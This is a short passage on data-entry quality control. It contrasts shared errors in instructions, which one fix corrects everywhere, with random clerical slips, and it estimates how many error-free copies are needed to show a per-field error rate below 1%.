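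A shared error is also easier to fix. Someone who notices it can correct the instructions once for every site, whereas no single correction fixes a hundred clerks' random slips. How much a shared error matters therefore depends on whether anyone is looking for it, and an average over all fields can easily hide one. Testing each kind of field separately works better but takes more data. Showing that none of 50 fields on a form goes wrong more than 1% of the time takes at least 300 error-free copies of each, or 15,000 fields in total.
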